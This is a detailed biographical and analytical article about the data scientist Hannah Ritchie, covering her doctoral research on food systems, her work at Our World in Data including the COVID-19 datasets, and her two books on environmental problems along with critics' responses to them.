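# Hannah Ritchie: from a geosciences PhD at Edinburgh to Our World in Data

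## Degrees at Edinburgh and the doctoral research on food

Hannah Ritchie (born 1993) is a Scottish data scientist who writes for general readers about climate change, energy, food and other environmental problems. She is deputy editor of Our World in Data, a free online publication of data and articles on large global problems, and a senior researcher at the University of Oxford. She is known mainly for two books and a newsletter, in which she uses long-run statistics to argue that people can solve many of these problems. She began her career researching food systems.

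The main dates:

- 2017: joins Our World in Data
- 2018: completes her PhD thesis and publishes papers on the Indian and global food systems
- 2023: becomes deputy editor of Our World in Data and gives a TED talk
- 2024: publishes her first book, *Not the End of the World*; joins Scotland's Just Transition Commission, which advises on the move to a low-carbon economy; becomes an honorary fellow of the Royal Statistical Society
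- 2025: publishes *Clearing the Air*
- 2026: renames her newsletter, "Sustainability by Numbers", as "By the Numbers"

Ritchie took all three of her degrees at the University of Edinburgh: a BSc in Environmental Geoscience, an MSc in Carbon Management and then a PhD in the School of GeoSciences. David Reay, from the same school, and Pete Higgins, from the Moray House School of Education, supervised her doctorate, and the Natural Environment Research Council, a UK public body, funded it. According to *Hannah Ritchie*, a profile by her doctoral training programme, E4 DTP, she also tutored on an online course in sustainability and social responsibility. A later profile, Oxford Martin School's *Dr Hannah Ritchie*, also lists a lectureship at Edinburgh in Sustainability, Society and Environment, and work on new interdisciplinary teaching.

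Ritchie began working with Our World in Data before she finished her thesis, though accounts of the order of events differ slightly. In a staff essay for Our World in Data (2024), she writes that its founder, Max Roser, hired her in 2017, when the whole team was small enough to share a car. Her thesis is dated June 2018. According to the E4 DTP profile, she first worked unpaid with Roser's group in her spare time, then started a four-year Oxford contract as soon as she submitted. She thanks Roser and his colleague Esteban Ortiz-Ospina in the thesis.

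### Following food from field to plate

Ritchie (2018), in *Global Food Systems*, asked whether a growing population can eat a nutritious diet within environmental limits. Feeding everyone would be easier if land use, water use and emissions didn't matter, and environmental damage would shrink if the world grew less food and let people go hungry. Doing both first requires knowing where food goes now, and four of the seven chapters cover this.

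Official farm statistics mostly come in tonnes, which Ritchie thought was the wrong unit. A tonne of soybeans and a tonne of barley do very different things for a diet, and a national total in tonnes gives no clue whether there is enough for the people who live there. So she converted everything into nutrients per person per day. The accounting goes roughly like this:

1. Take the mass of every crop harvested in a year from the food balance sheets, the national tables that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) compiles.
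2. Multiply each mass by the nutrient content of that crop, add up the results, and divide by the population and by 365.
3. Subtract losses at harvest and in storage, seed for the next crop, animal feed, and non-food uses such as biofuel. For a single country, correct for trade and changes in stocks too.
4. Add back the meat and dairy that the animals yield.
5. Subtract losses in processing, in distribution and in people's kitchens.
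6. Compare the remainder with what a person needs.

The second step is simple arithmetic. If a country of a billion people harvests 100 million tonnes of wheat, at 3,500 kilocalories (kcal) per kilogram, that provides about 960 kcal per person per day before any losses. Protein needs another correction because the body digests grain protein less well than protein from meat or milk. The steps for vitamins and minerals are the same as for calories.

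Ritchie, Reay and Higgins (2018), in *Beyond Calories*, applied this method to the whole world with data for 2011. After all the losses, 2,687 kcal and 63 grams of digestible protein remained per person per day, against a minimum energy need of 2,100 kcal and a protein need of 50 grams. Other researchers had already shown that the world grows enough calories for everyone, but the method adds a breakdown of the losses. More than half of the energy and protein in the world's crops is lost before consumption. Animal feed is the largest single loss, at about 1,500 kcal and 70 grams of protein per person per day, only part of which comes back as meat and milk.

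Feeding crops to animals has a benefit that calorie counts miss, because animal products are rich in lysine, an amino acid that people have to get from food. The world's crops as harvested contain 36.6 milligrams of lysine per gram of protein, below the 46.1 that people need. The food that finally reaches people contains 56.8, because it includes animal products. Ritchie and colleagues do not conclude from this that the world must eat meat, but they say that a large shift to plant-based diets would need far more land for pulses and legumes, which would probably reduce total calories.

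The food system loses a larger share of vitamins and minerals than of calories between field and consumer. Losses exceed 60 percent for each of the eight in the study except vitamin B12, partly because fruit and vegetables spoil. The world average still exceeds the requirement for all eight, but only narrowly for some, such as calcium (953 milligrams a day against a requirement of 877) and folate (313 micrograms against 299).

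Another chapter of the thesis tracks calories and protein by region from 1961 to 2013. In 2013 North American farms grew 19,062 kcal per person per day and African farms 3,309. Only 19 percent of the North American calories became food for North Americans, while the African figure was 79 percent. Ritchie calls this ratio "efficiency". Exports lower a region's score and imports raise it, so South Korea scores 244 percent. Excluding trade narrows the gap, to 25 percent for North America and 65 percent for Africa. Even then, a high score mostly means that people eat their crops directly, and hunger can still be widespread where the score is high.

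### The Indian case

The method is most useful for India, where its weak points are also easiest to see. In *Sustainable Food Security in India*, Ritchie, Reay and Higgins (2018) found that Indian farms produced 3,159 kcal per person per day in 2011. About 35 percent of this was lost, mostly on farms and in storage, which left 2,039 kcal, less than the 2,269 the average Indian needs. Digestible protein also fell just short, at 48 grams against the 50 needed.

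An average doesn't show who goes without, so Ritchie and her two co-authors had to assume a distribution. They used a log-normal curve (a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side) and the FAO's figure for how widely food intake varies in India. The requirement is about 0.4 standard deviations above the middle of that curve, which puts about 66 percent of people, or 826 million, below it.

That number deserves some suspicion because the 2,269 kcal is an average requirement, and people's needs vary with their size, age and work. If all Indians ate exactly what they needed, roughly half would still fall below the average. The paper's phrase "at risk" of falling below requirements is fair, but easy to misread as a count of the hungry. In the same chapter of the thesis, Ritchie puts the share of Indians who count as malnourished at about 15 percent.

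Ritchie and her co-authors checked their average of 2,039 kcal against India's household survey of 2011–12, which found average intakes of 2,206 kcal in towns and 2,233 in the countryside. Their figure was less than 10 percent lower, and they took this as grounds for confidence in the data. That seems reasonable for a picture of the whole food chain, but the shortfall they were measuring is itself only about 10 percent of the requirement. If the survey's average is used with the same distribution curve, the share of people below the requirement drops from 66 percent to about 53.

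They then projected the system forward, using the UN's population forecasts and assuming various improvements in farming. "Attainable yield" in the table means what farmers would harvest per hectare with the best management of water, pests and nutrients.

| Year and assumption | Kcal per person per day | Share of people below 2,269 kcal |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2,039 | 66% |
| 2030, no gain in yields | 1,665 | 89% |
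| 2030, supply-chain losses halved | 1,754 | 84% |
| 2030, 75% of attainable yield | 1,831 | 80% |
| 2050, no gain in yields | 1,405 | 97% |
| 2050, supply-chain losses halved | 1,661 | 89% |
| 2050, 90% of attainable yield | 2,099 | 62% |

Only the most ambitious scenario for 2050 returns India to about its 2011 level. (The figure of 1,675 kcal for a further 2030 scenario, with losses halved and yields at 50 percent of attainable, is inconsistent because it is lower than the figure for halving losses alone. The paper describes the yield scenarios as including the cut in losses, but their figures may leave it out.) Ritchie and colleagues concluded that India cannot feed itself well from its own fields and will have to import more. In 2011 India had 17.8 percent of the world's people and grew 10.8 percent of the world's calories.

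Ritchie and her co-authors say their 2050 figures for India are not forecasts, since real shortages would push up prices and change what people import, plant and eat. One important assumption is that meat will rise from 3.1 to 18.3 kilograms per person per year, with crops supplying all the additional feed. In 2011, Indian livestock lived largely on crop residues and pasture, and produced about as many calories as they ate in edible crops. The 2050 figures therefore assume a shift to more wasteful farming.

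The other assumption is that farmers go on planting the same mix of crops. It is probably the most important one, because a later study let the mix change and reached a much more hopeful result. That study, *India has natural resource capacity to achieve nutrition security reduce health risks*, models Indian farming that makes the best use of its land and water, and finds large untapped potential for vegetables, fruit and some traditional grains. The two results can both be true, because Ritchie and her supervisors tested whether India could achieve nutrition security by growing more of the same crops. In their discussion, they also call for a more varied diet that relies less on cereals.

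*Quantifying, Projecting, and Addressing India's Hidden Hunger* (Ritchie, Reay and Higgins, 2018), a companion paper, applies the same accounting to vitamins and minerals. The estimated shares of Indians at risk of deficiency are 94 percent for calcium, 89 percent for vitamins A and B12, 81 percent for folate, 41 percent for iron and 25 percent for zinc. For zinc, an outside estimate of 31 percent in 2005 is reasonably close. The figures leave out supplements and fortified foods, so they may overstate some deficiencies. They also leave out nutrient losses from cooking, which has the opposite effect.

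The balance sheets stop at the national level, so the method cannot show how food is shared between Indian states, between rich and poor households, or between men and women in the same family. The curve for India is an assumption about inequality, which Ritchie and her co-authors kept fixed to 2050. The loss rates are regional averages for South and Southeast Asia. Where countries report badly, FAO experts fill the gaps with estimates. Ritchie says that nobody should use the results to plan help for particular households, and that household surveys are better for that purpose. She defends the method on the grounds that no other data cover the full chain and that anyone can repeat the analysis for another country. Chen, Chaudhary and Mathys (2021), in *Nutrient Adequacy of Global Food Production*, did similar accounting for 191 countries and 24 nutrients.

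The last three chapters address the environmental half of the question. In one, Ritchie calculated the emissions that would result if people followed national dietary guidelines. Most of the guidelines were incompatible with climate targets, and the recommended American and Australian diets would reduce emissions very little by 2050 compared with business as usual. In another, she found that meat substitutes could cut both emissions and early deaths, but that the size of the benefit depends heavily on their price and on whether people will eat them. The last chapter gives what she describes as the first estimate of global greenhouse gas emissions from fish farming, equivalent to about 227 million tonnes (± 61 million) of carbon dioxide a year. The answer to her question is therefore roughly yes, but not with the diets that rich countries eat or even recommend.

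### MacKay and Rosling

Ritchie says she got her way of working from two people. One is David MacKay (1967–2016), a Cambridge physicist who published *Sustainable Energy – without the hot air* in 2008. The book sold over 75,000 hard copies and was downloaded more than 557,000 times, according to the University of Cambridge's *Sustainable energy*. In a talk abstract also titled *Sustainable energy*, MacKay (2007) makes fun of a debate in which every quantity is "huge" and switching off phone chargers passes for a solution. He proposed putting all the quantities in the same unit and comparing them. On the introductory page of her newsletter, Sustainability by Numbers, Ritchie writes that the book changed how she sees the world, because MacKay stepped back from the details and used data to work out what Britain's energy system looked like and whether it could reach net zero. She wanted to use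 "without the hot air" for the newsletter's name until she learned that the phrase was copyrighted.

Ritchie's thesis counted food in kilocalories per person per day for much the same reason that MacKay counted energy in kilowatt-hours per person per day. But when she revisited his figures in 2023 using a newer Oxford study, she found that Britain's potential for wind and solar power is much larger than he thought, and the costs far lower (Renew Extra Weekly, 2023).

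The other is Hans Rosling, the Swedish physician who co-founded Gapminder, a foundation that explains global development with statistics. Ritchie recalls in her essay for Our World in Data that she used to refresh the headlines every half hour and believe she was well informed. Rosling's work persuaded her that single events are a poor guide to the lives of eight billion people, and that only long-run statistics can show how those lives are changing. In an interview, Collab Fund's *Six Questions for Hannah Ritchie, Our World In Data*, she credits him with much of her change from a "fierce pessimist" to an "impatient optimist". These are recollections from years later, and the thesis itself is not especially cheerful. She told the podcast Cleaning Up (2023) that the long-run work at Our World in Data also builds on Rosling and Gapminder. People used to see the team as "the good news guys",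 she said, though it was trying to show how the world is changing, and many measures of human wellbeing happen to have improved.

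## Work at Our World in Data

Two institutions produce Our World in Data. Researchers in the University of Oxford's Programme on Global Development are its scientific editors. The Global Change Data Lab, a registered charity, owns and publishes the site and maintains the data tools, according to Our World in Data's *Board of Trustees*. Max Roser and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina direct the charity. Two of its trustees, Andrew Dilnot and Michael Blastland, created *More or Less*, a BBC radio programme about statistics.

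The charity Global Change Data Lab took in £4.55 million in 2025 and spent £3.16 million, according to its *Trustees' Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2026). Donations from 886 readers came to £277,729, about 6 percent of income. The Gates Foundation gave £1.47 million, nearly a third of income, for work on health and development. Our World in Data's *How we're funded* (2024) also lists the Wellcome Trust, the Skip Foundation, Coefficient Giving and the Mohn Westlake Foundation as current funders.

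No funder has editorial control, according to Our World in Data's *Frequently asked questions*, and the team applies only for grants on topics it already wants to cover. The same page describes most of the funding as unrestricted, meaning the charity can spend it as it likes. That was true in 2025, when 56 percent of grants and donations were unrestricted, but in 2024 only 30 percent were. A foundation without editorial control can still affect which topics get the most staff time, and the trustees name dependence on a few large donors as a risk.

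The charity had an average of 14 employees in 2025. It spent more on outside professional services than on direct staff costs, so the working team is probably larger. That year it updated more than 450 datasets and published more than 200 articles, short data notes and topic pages. The site had about 60 million page views, while the charts had over 600 million on Wikipedia, so most people who see the team's work see it elsewhere.

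Ritchie joined Our World in Data by writing to Roser unprompted. In her early post *We're hiring! Why I work at OWID*, she dates her involvement to April 2017 and calls herself "a researcher". Her background in food, energy and the environment filled a gap in the site's coverage. Profiles elsewhere give her various titles, but according to Our World in Data's staff page, she was Head of Research before she became Deputy Editor and Science Outreach Lead in 2023. She still writes, and now also edits and recruits other writers.

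### How an article is made

Ritchie has a lot of freedom to choose the questions her articles start from, as long as they help readers understand one of the world's largest problems. In her staff essay for Our World in Data, she says she can spend a month reading about farming in Africa, or two if the article needs it. She never wanted to spend her career on one narrow subject, and she credits the specialists who do with producing the work that she and her colleagues bring together.

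The team nearly always uses data produced by others, drawing on international bodies such as the World Bank, specialist institutes, academic papers and government statistics. In an early post, Ritchie describes judging the sources, cleaning and combining the data, and often converting the figures into a form general readers can understand. Data analysts now do much of this work. She says they are far better at it than she is, which leaves her free to research and write.

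Colleagues then critique the draft. In the early days, Ritchie, Roser and Ortiz-Ospina critiqued each other's work before publication. Since the other two are economists, her environmental pieces had to stand up to an economist's objections.

In an April 2026 job notice, *We're looking for a writer*, Ritchie (2026) asks for someone who can find a memorable framing for a hard idea and is also obsessed with the caveats. She calls finding such people the hardest part of being deputy editor. The post pays £80,000 to £120,000. Before hiring anyone, the charity has candidates write two articles with Ritchie as their editor, and it pays for both whether or not it publishes them. She explains that a portfolio is a poor guide to whether a writer shares the team's sense of which questions matter.

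Work on an article continues after publication because the data keep changing. An article dated October 2022, for example, gives the average decline in the Living Planet Index, which measures the size of monitored animal populations, as 73 percent, a figure from the index's 2024 edition. Live charts also change with each update, so the site offers fixed, archived versions for anyone who needs to cite an exact figure.

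*How much development aid is spent on climate change?* (Ritchie and Arriagada, 2026), an article published in October, shows the whole process. According to the byline, Ritchie did the writing and Pablo Arriagada the data. Ritchie had long wondered whether climate projects take money from bed nets, HIV treatment and child nutrition, but had no good data. Then someone pointed her to the Rio markers, a database from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It tags aid projects by whether they aim at environmental goals, including cutting emissions (mitigation) and coping with a changing climate (adaptation).

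The result depends mostly on which aid total is used as the denominator. The database covers only bilateral aid, which one country gives directly to another and which makes up about 90 percent of all aid, according to the article. Donors committed about $210 billion in bilateral aid in 2024. About $65 billion of this went to costs such as hosting refugees in the donor country, administration and debt relief, which have no project to tag. The remaining $145 billion went to specific projects, and $50 billion of that has a climate tag.

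The tag is the weak point because a project gets it even if climate is only a secondary objective, and the database then counts the project's full cost. A $100 million water scheme with a modest drought component would add $100 million to climate aid. More than half of the $50 billion went to projects with climate as a secondary objective, so projects mainly about climate received less than $25 billion. The last column of the table is based on that limit.

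| Compared with, in 2024 | All climate-tagged projects | Climate as main objective |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral aid for specific projects | 34% | under 17% |
| All bilateral aid | 24% | under 12% |
| All development aid | about one-fifth | under 11% |

(The bottom row assumes that international organisations spend nothing on climate, so the true shares are probably a little higher.)

The choice of column matters a great deal for Ritchie's original worry that climate spending displaces other aid. She thinks many of the secondary projects would have gone ahead anyway, and a water scheme that a donor would have paid for regardless hasn't taken money from bed nets. The one-fifth figure is therefore a poor measure of displacement. The definition of "climate" is also loose enough for donors to overstate what they give, according to Devex's *The top 5 climate donors*.

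The trend is less certain than the level. Climate-tagged projects rose from 18 percent of project aid in 2010 to 34 percent in 2024, but about a third of the 2010 money had not been screened for climate aims, and Ritchie warns that the 2010 figure is probably too low. If the unscreened third had contained climate projects at the same rate as the rest, the 2010 share would have been about 27 percent and the rise much smaller.

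All of these are also commitments, which donors may pay over several years or never. Two weeks after the article appeared, Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz (2026), in *The Climate Finance Files*, tried to match promises to payments and found that rich countries paid $60.4 billion in public climate finance in 2024, against the $101.6 billion in official statistics. Their total includes money through development banks, so the same discount can't simply be applied to Ritchie's $50 billion, but actual climate aid may well be smaller than her headline suggests.

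### The COVID-19 data

Our World in Data had six staff when the pandemic began, and the early figures were awkward to use. In a 2022 oral history, University of Oxford's *Dr Max Roser*, Roser describes copying out the first World Health Organization (WHO) numbers by hand with Ritchie. The team later took its data on confirmed cases and deaths from the EU's disease control agency and then, from the end of November 2020, from Johns Hopkins University. No international body was collecting figures on tests, so the team collected them itself.

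Case counts are hard to interpret without the number of tests. If two countries each report 1,000 new cases in a day, one from 50,000 tests and the other from 4,000, then 2 percent of tests are positive in the first country and 25 percent in the second. The second country is probably missing many more infections.

*A cross-country database of COVID-19 testing* (Hasell, Mathieu and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team gathered testing figures from press releases, government dashboards and health ministries' social media accounts. Staff entered some figures by hand as they were published. Where a government published in a regular format, a script fetched the figures every day. For a few countries, the team relied on unofficial groups already copying the official data. Each day it picked three figures at random from those groups' copies and checked them against the original source. By 31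 August 2020, the database covered 94 countries with 69 percent of the world's population.

The main difficulty was that governments counted different things. Some reported the number of people tested and others the number of tests or samples, so a person tested three times might count once or three times. Some included tests still waiting for a result. Governments also revised their totals. Poland, for example, removed 236,927 samples from its count on a single day in August 2020. The team kept such corrections in the data and wrote a description of what each country's series measured.

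Many countries didn't report daily either. For gaps of up to 21 days, the team assumed that tests were spread evenly, so if a country's running total rose from 10,000 one Monday to 17,000 the next, they counted 1,000 tests a day. They then took a seven-day average. This makes the charts readable but makes some countries' reporting look steadier than it was. The data were good enough to show that a country was hardly testing, but much less suited to ranking two countries with similar rates. Hasell and colleagues warn that differences in reporting affect every comparison.

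The vaccination dataset followed in the winter of 2020–21, again compiled from official figures that governments released separately. *Nature Human Behaviour* published a paper on it in May 2021. In his oral history, Roser credits Edouard Mathieu, who joined in 2020 and became head of data, with building the tools and improving the data.

By 2021 the COVID-19 pages had reached more than 130 million users, according to the notes to a podcast interview, *Max Roser on building the world's best source of COVID-19 data*. The notes list the BBC, the *New York Times*, the World Bank, Donald Trump, Anthony Fauci and the head of the WHO among the users. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre, used the testing data in its pandemic models. The team had started by copying out the WHO's figures and ended up supplying the WHO with data. In *Best practices for government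 agencies to publish data* (2024), the team drew on this experience to advise governments on how to publish figures that others can use.

Ritchie became the public face of some of this work, which was a team project led by Roser. She helped him with the first figures, wrote explanations for readers and co-authored both dataset papers. Joe Hasell is first author of the testing paper, on which she is last of eight, and Mathieu is first author of the vaccination paper, on which she is second. Other colleagues worked on presenting the data. Vaughan (2021), in *The pandemic by numbers*, interviewed her for *New Scientist* about producing data that presidents and the public relied on. Her author page at *TIME* quotes *New Scientist* as calling her "The woman who gave COVID-19 data to the world", which is too much credit for one person.

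### Food miles

Ritchie complained in her early post that people worry about small environmental choices and miss the large ones. Her best-known example is local food. In a January 2020 article for Our World in Data, she concluded that what people eat matters far more than where it comes from. She used a 2018 study by Joseph Poore and Thomas Nemecek, who had combined data from about 38,000 farms.

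Transport accounts for less than 10 percent of greenhouse gas emissions for most foods, and about 0.5 percent for beef from beef herds. In the figures Ritchie used, producing a kilogram of that beef emitted about 60 kilograms of greenhouse gases, against about 1 kilogram for peas. Land clearing and methane from cattle cause most of the difference. Buying beef from a neighboring farm therefore reduces emissions very little compared with eating something else.

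Distance adds little to a food's carbon footprint because most food that crosses oceans goes by ship. Moving a tonne of chilled food one kilometre by sea emits about 0.023 kilograms of CO2 equivalent. Shipping a kilogram of avocados 9,000 kilometres from Mexico to Britain therefore emits about 0.2 kilograms, roughly 8 percent of the avocados' footprint.

Air freight is the main exception. It emits about 50 times as much per tonne and kilometre, and the same avocados would add about 10 kilograms if they were flown. Only about 0.16 percent of food transport, measured in tonne-kilometres, goes by air, but it includes foods that spoil fast and sell at a high price, such as some asparagus, green beans and berries. Labels rarely show how a food travelled, so Ritchie advises avoiding perishable produce from far away. Local food can also be the worse choice out of season, when growers have to heat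 a greenhouse to produce what grows outdoors in warmer countries.

The transport share also depends on what counts as transport. In 2022 Mengyu Li and colleagues estimated it at about 19 percent of the food system's emissions, several times the earlier estimates, because they included moving fertiliser, machinery and other supplies to farms as well as moving the food. The higher figure matters for cutting freight emissions, but it does much less to strengthen the case for local beef, since a nearby farm also needs supplies from elsewhere and its cattle produce the same methane.

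### Outside posts and honours

Ritchie is an honorary fellow of the Royal Statistical Society and at the University of Edinburgh. She also sits on Scotland's Just Transition Commission and the advisory board of Ember, a think tank that publishes data on electricity.

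## The two books and their critics

*Not the End of the World* came out in Britain on 11 January 2024 and soon reached the bestseller lists. In it Ritchie draws on years of work on separate environmental problems to argue that people alive today could be the first to live sustainably. In *Hannah Ritchie on why it makes sense to be optimistic*, an interview with the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, she recalls that her early pessimism nearly drove her out of the field. While writing the book she kept a picture of her younger self by the computer, according to the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ (2024).

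### What "sustainable" means

Ritchie counts a generation as sustainable if it meets the needs of people alive now and limits environmental damage enough to protect future generations and other species. The definition follows the UN's 1987 Brundtland report, which made "sustainable development" a common phrase.

No generation has met that standard. Earlier societies mostly did little environmental damage, but only because their populations were small, and they were small because about half of all children died before adulthood. Even when the world had perhaps 5 million people, humans helped wipe out more than 100 of the largest mammal species, mostly by overhunting. In the last two centuries child mortality, hunger and extreme poverty have fallen a long way, but this progress has done great damage to forests and the climate. Ritchie thinks people can now keep those gains and repair the damage.

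In their joint review, *The limits of number-crunching*, seven political philosophers (Draper, Hopster and colleagues, 2024) call the book's definition a self-serving reading of Brundtland. They would use "sustainable" in the ecological sense of living within what ecosystems can support, which many past societies did. But they agree that no society has met everyone's basic needs while staying within ecological limits. That is Ritchie's claim in other words, so this part of the dispute is mostly about what "sustainable" means.

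Their other, stronger objection is that data cannot determine which goals people should have, and that a world could pass both of Ritchie's tests while being grossly unfair or undemocratic. She more or less concedes the first point when she tells 80,000 Hours that her definition is for those who "care about human suffering", which is a reasonable moral starting point but doesn't come from the data.

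### From data to advice: the air pollution chapter

The book has a chapter on each of seven problems. The table lists the main remedies, drawn from interviews with Ritchie and a review in BJGP Life, a magazine for family doctors.

| Problem | Main remedies |
|---|---|
| Air pollution | Strict emission rules, cleaner fuels |
| Climate change | Low-carbon electricity, electric transport and heating |
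| Deforestation | Higher crop yields, less beef |
| Food production | Higher yields, less meat and dairy, less waste |
| Biodiversity loss | Progress on the other six |
| Ocean plastics | Better waste collection and secure landfill |
| Overfishing | Smaller catches, fish farming |

Ritchie doesn't like ranking environmental problems because many of the remedies overlap. Burning less coal, for instance, helps with both air pollution and climate change. But she puts air pollution first in terms of deaths today.

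*Deaths from air pollution are high, but the data contains hope* (Ritchie, 2024), an extract from that chapter, starts with Britain, where emissions of nitrogen oxides have fallen 76 percent from their peak, volatile organic compounds 73 percent, carbon monoxide 90 percent and black carbon 94 percent. Ritchie gives most of the credit to regulation. Britain passed its first Clean Air Act in 1956, after London's Great Smog, and the United States passed its own in 1970. Governments kept tightening the rules, so industry had to learn to remove sulphur from coal smoke and build cleaner engines.

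She then generalises using the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises as a poor country industrialises, peaks at middle incomes, and falls once people are comfortable enough to demand clean air. China has passed its peak and India is close to it. Britain and America took two centuries to go through this rise and fall, and countries now are doing it about four times as fast. Ritchie warns that many other environmental measures don't follow the curve.

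Ritchie finally turns from emissions to deaths. The World Health Organization puts deaths from air pollution at 7 million a year, and other estimates range from 6.7 million to at least 9 million. Smoking kills about 8 million. The annual toll from air pollution has hardly changed for decades, even though the world's population has grown and includes many more old people, who are most at risk. By some estimates the death rate has halved since 1990, and Ritchie concludes that the world is probably close to "peak pollution deaths".

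World population has grown by roughly half since 1990, so a flat toll means deaths per person have fallen by about a third. The rest of the halving presumably comes from adjusting for age. A 70-year-old today may well run half the risk of one in 1990, but there will be many more 70-year-olds in 2050, which could keep total deaths high even as the air gets cleaner. The fall in the death rate is therefore better established than the peak in total deaths.

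Ritchie recommends regulating pollution and spreading clean technology sooner. For indoor smoke, which still kills two to three million people a year, she recommends helping households escape poverty and stop cooking with wood and dung. A later Our World in Data article argues against taking the Kuznets curve as a reason to wait for growth to reduce pollution, because another transition lasting centuries would expose billions of people to dirty air for most of their lives.

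### Decoupling and the argument about growth

The book's argument depends on decoupling, which means that economic output rises while an environmental harm falls or grows more slowly. If damage always rose with income, lifting billions of people out of poverty would wreck the environment, and Ritchie's two tests would conflict. She needs the strong version, absolute decoupling, where the harm itself falls as the economy grows, as air pollution clearly has in Britain.

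A country can cut the carbon emissions from its own territory by importing goods it used to make, so Ritchie uses consumption-based emissions, which count the carbon in imports. She writes that many countries have reduced even these while their economies grew. She attributes this mainly to falling prices for low-carbon technology. She told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that the battery in a modern Tesla would have cost about $1 million in 1990 but by then cost about $13,000. Solar panels had become more than 90 percent cheaper in a decade. Early buyers paid high prices, and their purchases made the technology cheaper for later buyers.

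In *A response to Hannah Ritchie*, Timothée Parrique attacks Ritchie's argument from the side of degrowth, the planned reduction of production and consumption in rich countries. He asks for studies to support her claim that eight pressures, including carbon emissions, deforestation and water pollution, are "all falling" in those countries. He also points out that reviews find no absolute decoupling for material footprint, the raw materials behind everything a country consumes. Material footprint isn't on Ritchie's list, so they could both be right, but it is a large omission.

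His main objection is that emissions are falling too slowly. He cites a 2023 study led by Jefim Vogel, which found eleven countries with absolute decoupling of consumption-based emissions. At their recent pace, these countries would need more than 220 years on average to get close to zero. If "close to zero" means a 95 percent cut, their emissions are falling by about 1.4 percent a year. The same cut would take about 58 years at 5 percent a year and about 28 years at 10 percent.

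Ritchie concedes most of this. In the book she calls the speed of decoupling "the big question" and says that rich countries are not cutting emissions anywhere near fast enough. But she disputes the assumption that change will continue in a straight line. In a podcast interview, Then Do Better's *Hannah Ritchie Transcript*, she says that new technologies tend to follow an S-curve, growing slowly at first and then very fast, and that the International Energy Agency has underestimated solar power year after year.

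That is a good reason to distrust the 220-year figure, but it doesn't show that emissions will fall quickly, because sales can change much faster than the stock of things already in use. Ritchie herself makes this point about cars, noting that someone who buys a petrol car today will probably drive it for 15 years. If consumption-based emissions in rich countries are still falling by only one or two percent a year in the mid-2030s, Parrique will have been right about the pace. Mongabay (2024), an environmental news site, cites studies on both sides of the decoupling debate.

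Ritchie and Parrique are closer on degrowth than the book suggests. Ritchie gives it about two and a half pages, arguing that the world is too poor to end poverty by redistribution alone. She writes that the global economy would have to grow fivefold for everyone to live near the poverty line of rich countries. Parrique answers that nobody wants poor countries to stop growing. He says degrowth is for the rich and is supposed to leave more room for everyone else. If he gives up his weekend flight to Stockholm, for example, someone much poorer can use the carbon.

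When Mongabay's Rachel Donald asked her about Parrique's version of degrowth, Ritchie said she was "agnostic" about growth in rich countries. Her remaining objection is political, as she can't see a leader winning support for a smaller economy and would rather spend the next 10 or 20 years decarbonising. The fivefold figure doesn't rebut Parrique's version, because he expects poor countries to grow, and both sides are guessing about whether voters would accept it. Ritchie also wants people to eat less beef, fly less and waste less food, and admits that some of this is in line with degrowth.

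### *Clearing the Air*

Readers of Ritchie's first book had far more questions about climate change than one chapter could answer, which led her to write a second, according to Our World in Data's *Hannah Ritchie’s new book on tackling climate change is out now* (2025). *Clearing the Air* answers 50 questions on subjects from heat pumps and nuclear power to geoengineering. Chatto & Windus published it in Britain on 18 September 2025. MIT Press published the North American edition on 17 February 2026, two weeks earlier than first planned. An updated British paperback followed on 3 September 2026, with a new subtitle that drops the word "hopeful".

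Many of the answers compare an alarming number with a bigger one. Wind turbines in the United States kill a couple of million birds a year, Ritchie says in Living on Earth's *'Clearing the Air' and Climate Solutions Hope* (2026), while cats kill billions. These totals don't reflect the particular danger turbines pose to birds of prey, which cats seldom catch. Ritchie does mention birds of prey, and she describes what operators can do for them. For example, switching turbines off at very low speeds cuts bird deaths by more than half and loses about 0.1 percent of the energy.

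**Is it too late?** *Don't Let Climate Fatalism Become a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, an adapted extract, begins with Mark Lynas's *Six Degrees*, which terrified Ritchie when she was 14. Lynas now endorses her book. Many people still think that 5 or 6°C of warming is inevitable. Ritchie writes that with current policies, the world might reach 2.5 to 3°C above preindustrial temperatures by 2100. The figure would be 2.4°C if countries met their 2030 targets and then did nothing more, and 1.8°C if they met all their net-zero pledges.

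Ritchie, on the other hand, calls the target of staying below 1.5°C "dead". The world could still meet it if emissions stopped tomorrow, but they won't. She thinks pretending otherwise is harmful because countries lose time they need to prepare for a hotter world, and the public will lose trust when the world passes a limit that people kept calling reachable. She also dislikes treating the number as a cliff edge. Damage grows with every tenth of a degree, so 1.7°C is better than 1.9°C, and cutting emissions is worthwhile at any temperature.

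The obvious objection to Ritchie's picture of damage rising steadily with warming is that there are tipping points, thresholds beyond which a system changes irreversibly. Ritchie replies that the planet has many of them. The Greenland ice sheet, the Amazon and tropical corals each have their own threshold, and the ice sheets would take centuries or longer to melt. Several tipping points together might add 0.3 or 0.4°C, which is serious but far from runaway warming. Tipping points do complicate her picture, since one tenth of a degree could matter much more than the next. But nobody knows exactly where the thresholds are, so each tenth still adds to the risk.

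The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2024) agrees that every fraction of a degree counts, but still wants to keep the 1.5°C target. If the world overshoots, he argues, governments should limit the excess and bring temperatures back down. Ritchie's case works well against the promise that warming can stay below 1.5°C, but less well against using 1.5°C as a level to return to, especially as she values net-zero pledges for giving people something to hold governments to. Temperature measurements can't show whether governments do more with the slogan or without it.

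Before the book, Ritchie had examined whether there are enough minerals for the energy transition in her newsletter, Sustainability by Numbers. In *The world has enough minerals for low-carbon electricity*, she used a study by Seaver Wang and colleagues of 75 ways to run the world's electricity while keeping warming below 1.5 or 2°C. Mineral reserves were sufficient. The study left out electric cars and power grids, which need a lot of lithium and copper, so she added them in *We have enough minerals for the energy transition*. She still concluded that there were enough minerals, but warned about supply in the medium term. She also cautioned that nobody knows the exact demand, partly because battery chemistry keeps changing.

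On mining damage, she told Living on Earth that a clean energy system will need hundreds of millions of tonnes of materials over several decades. The world digs up about 15 billion tonnes of fossil fuels every year. The gap is so large that the general point probably holds, but the comparison makes clean energy look better than it should if the smaller figure covers only finished metal. Copper ore is often less than 1 percent copper, so producing a tonne of metal can require digging up more than 100 tonnes of rock. Coal mines also move a lot of waste rock, and a fair comparison would include it for both clean energy and fossil fuels.

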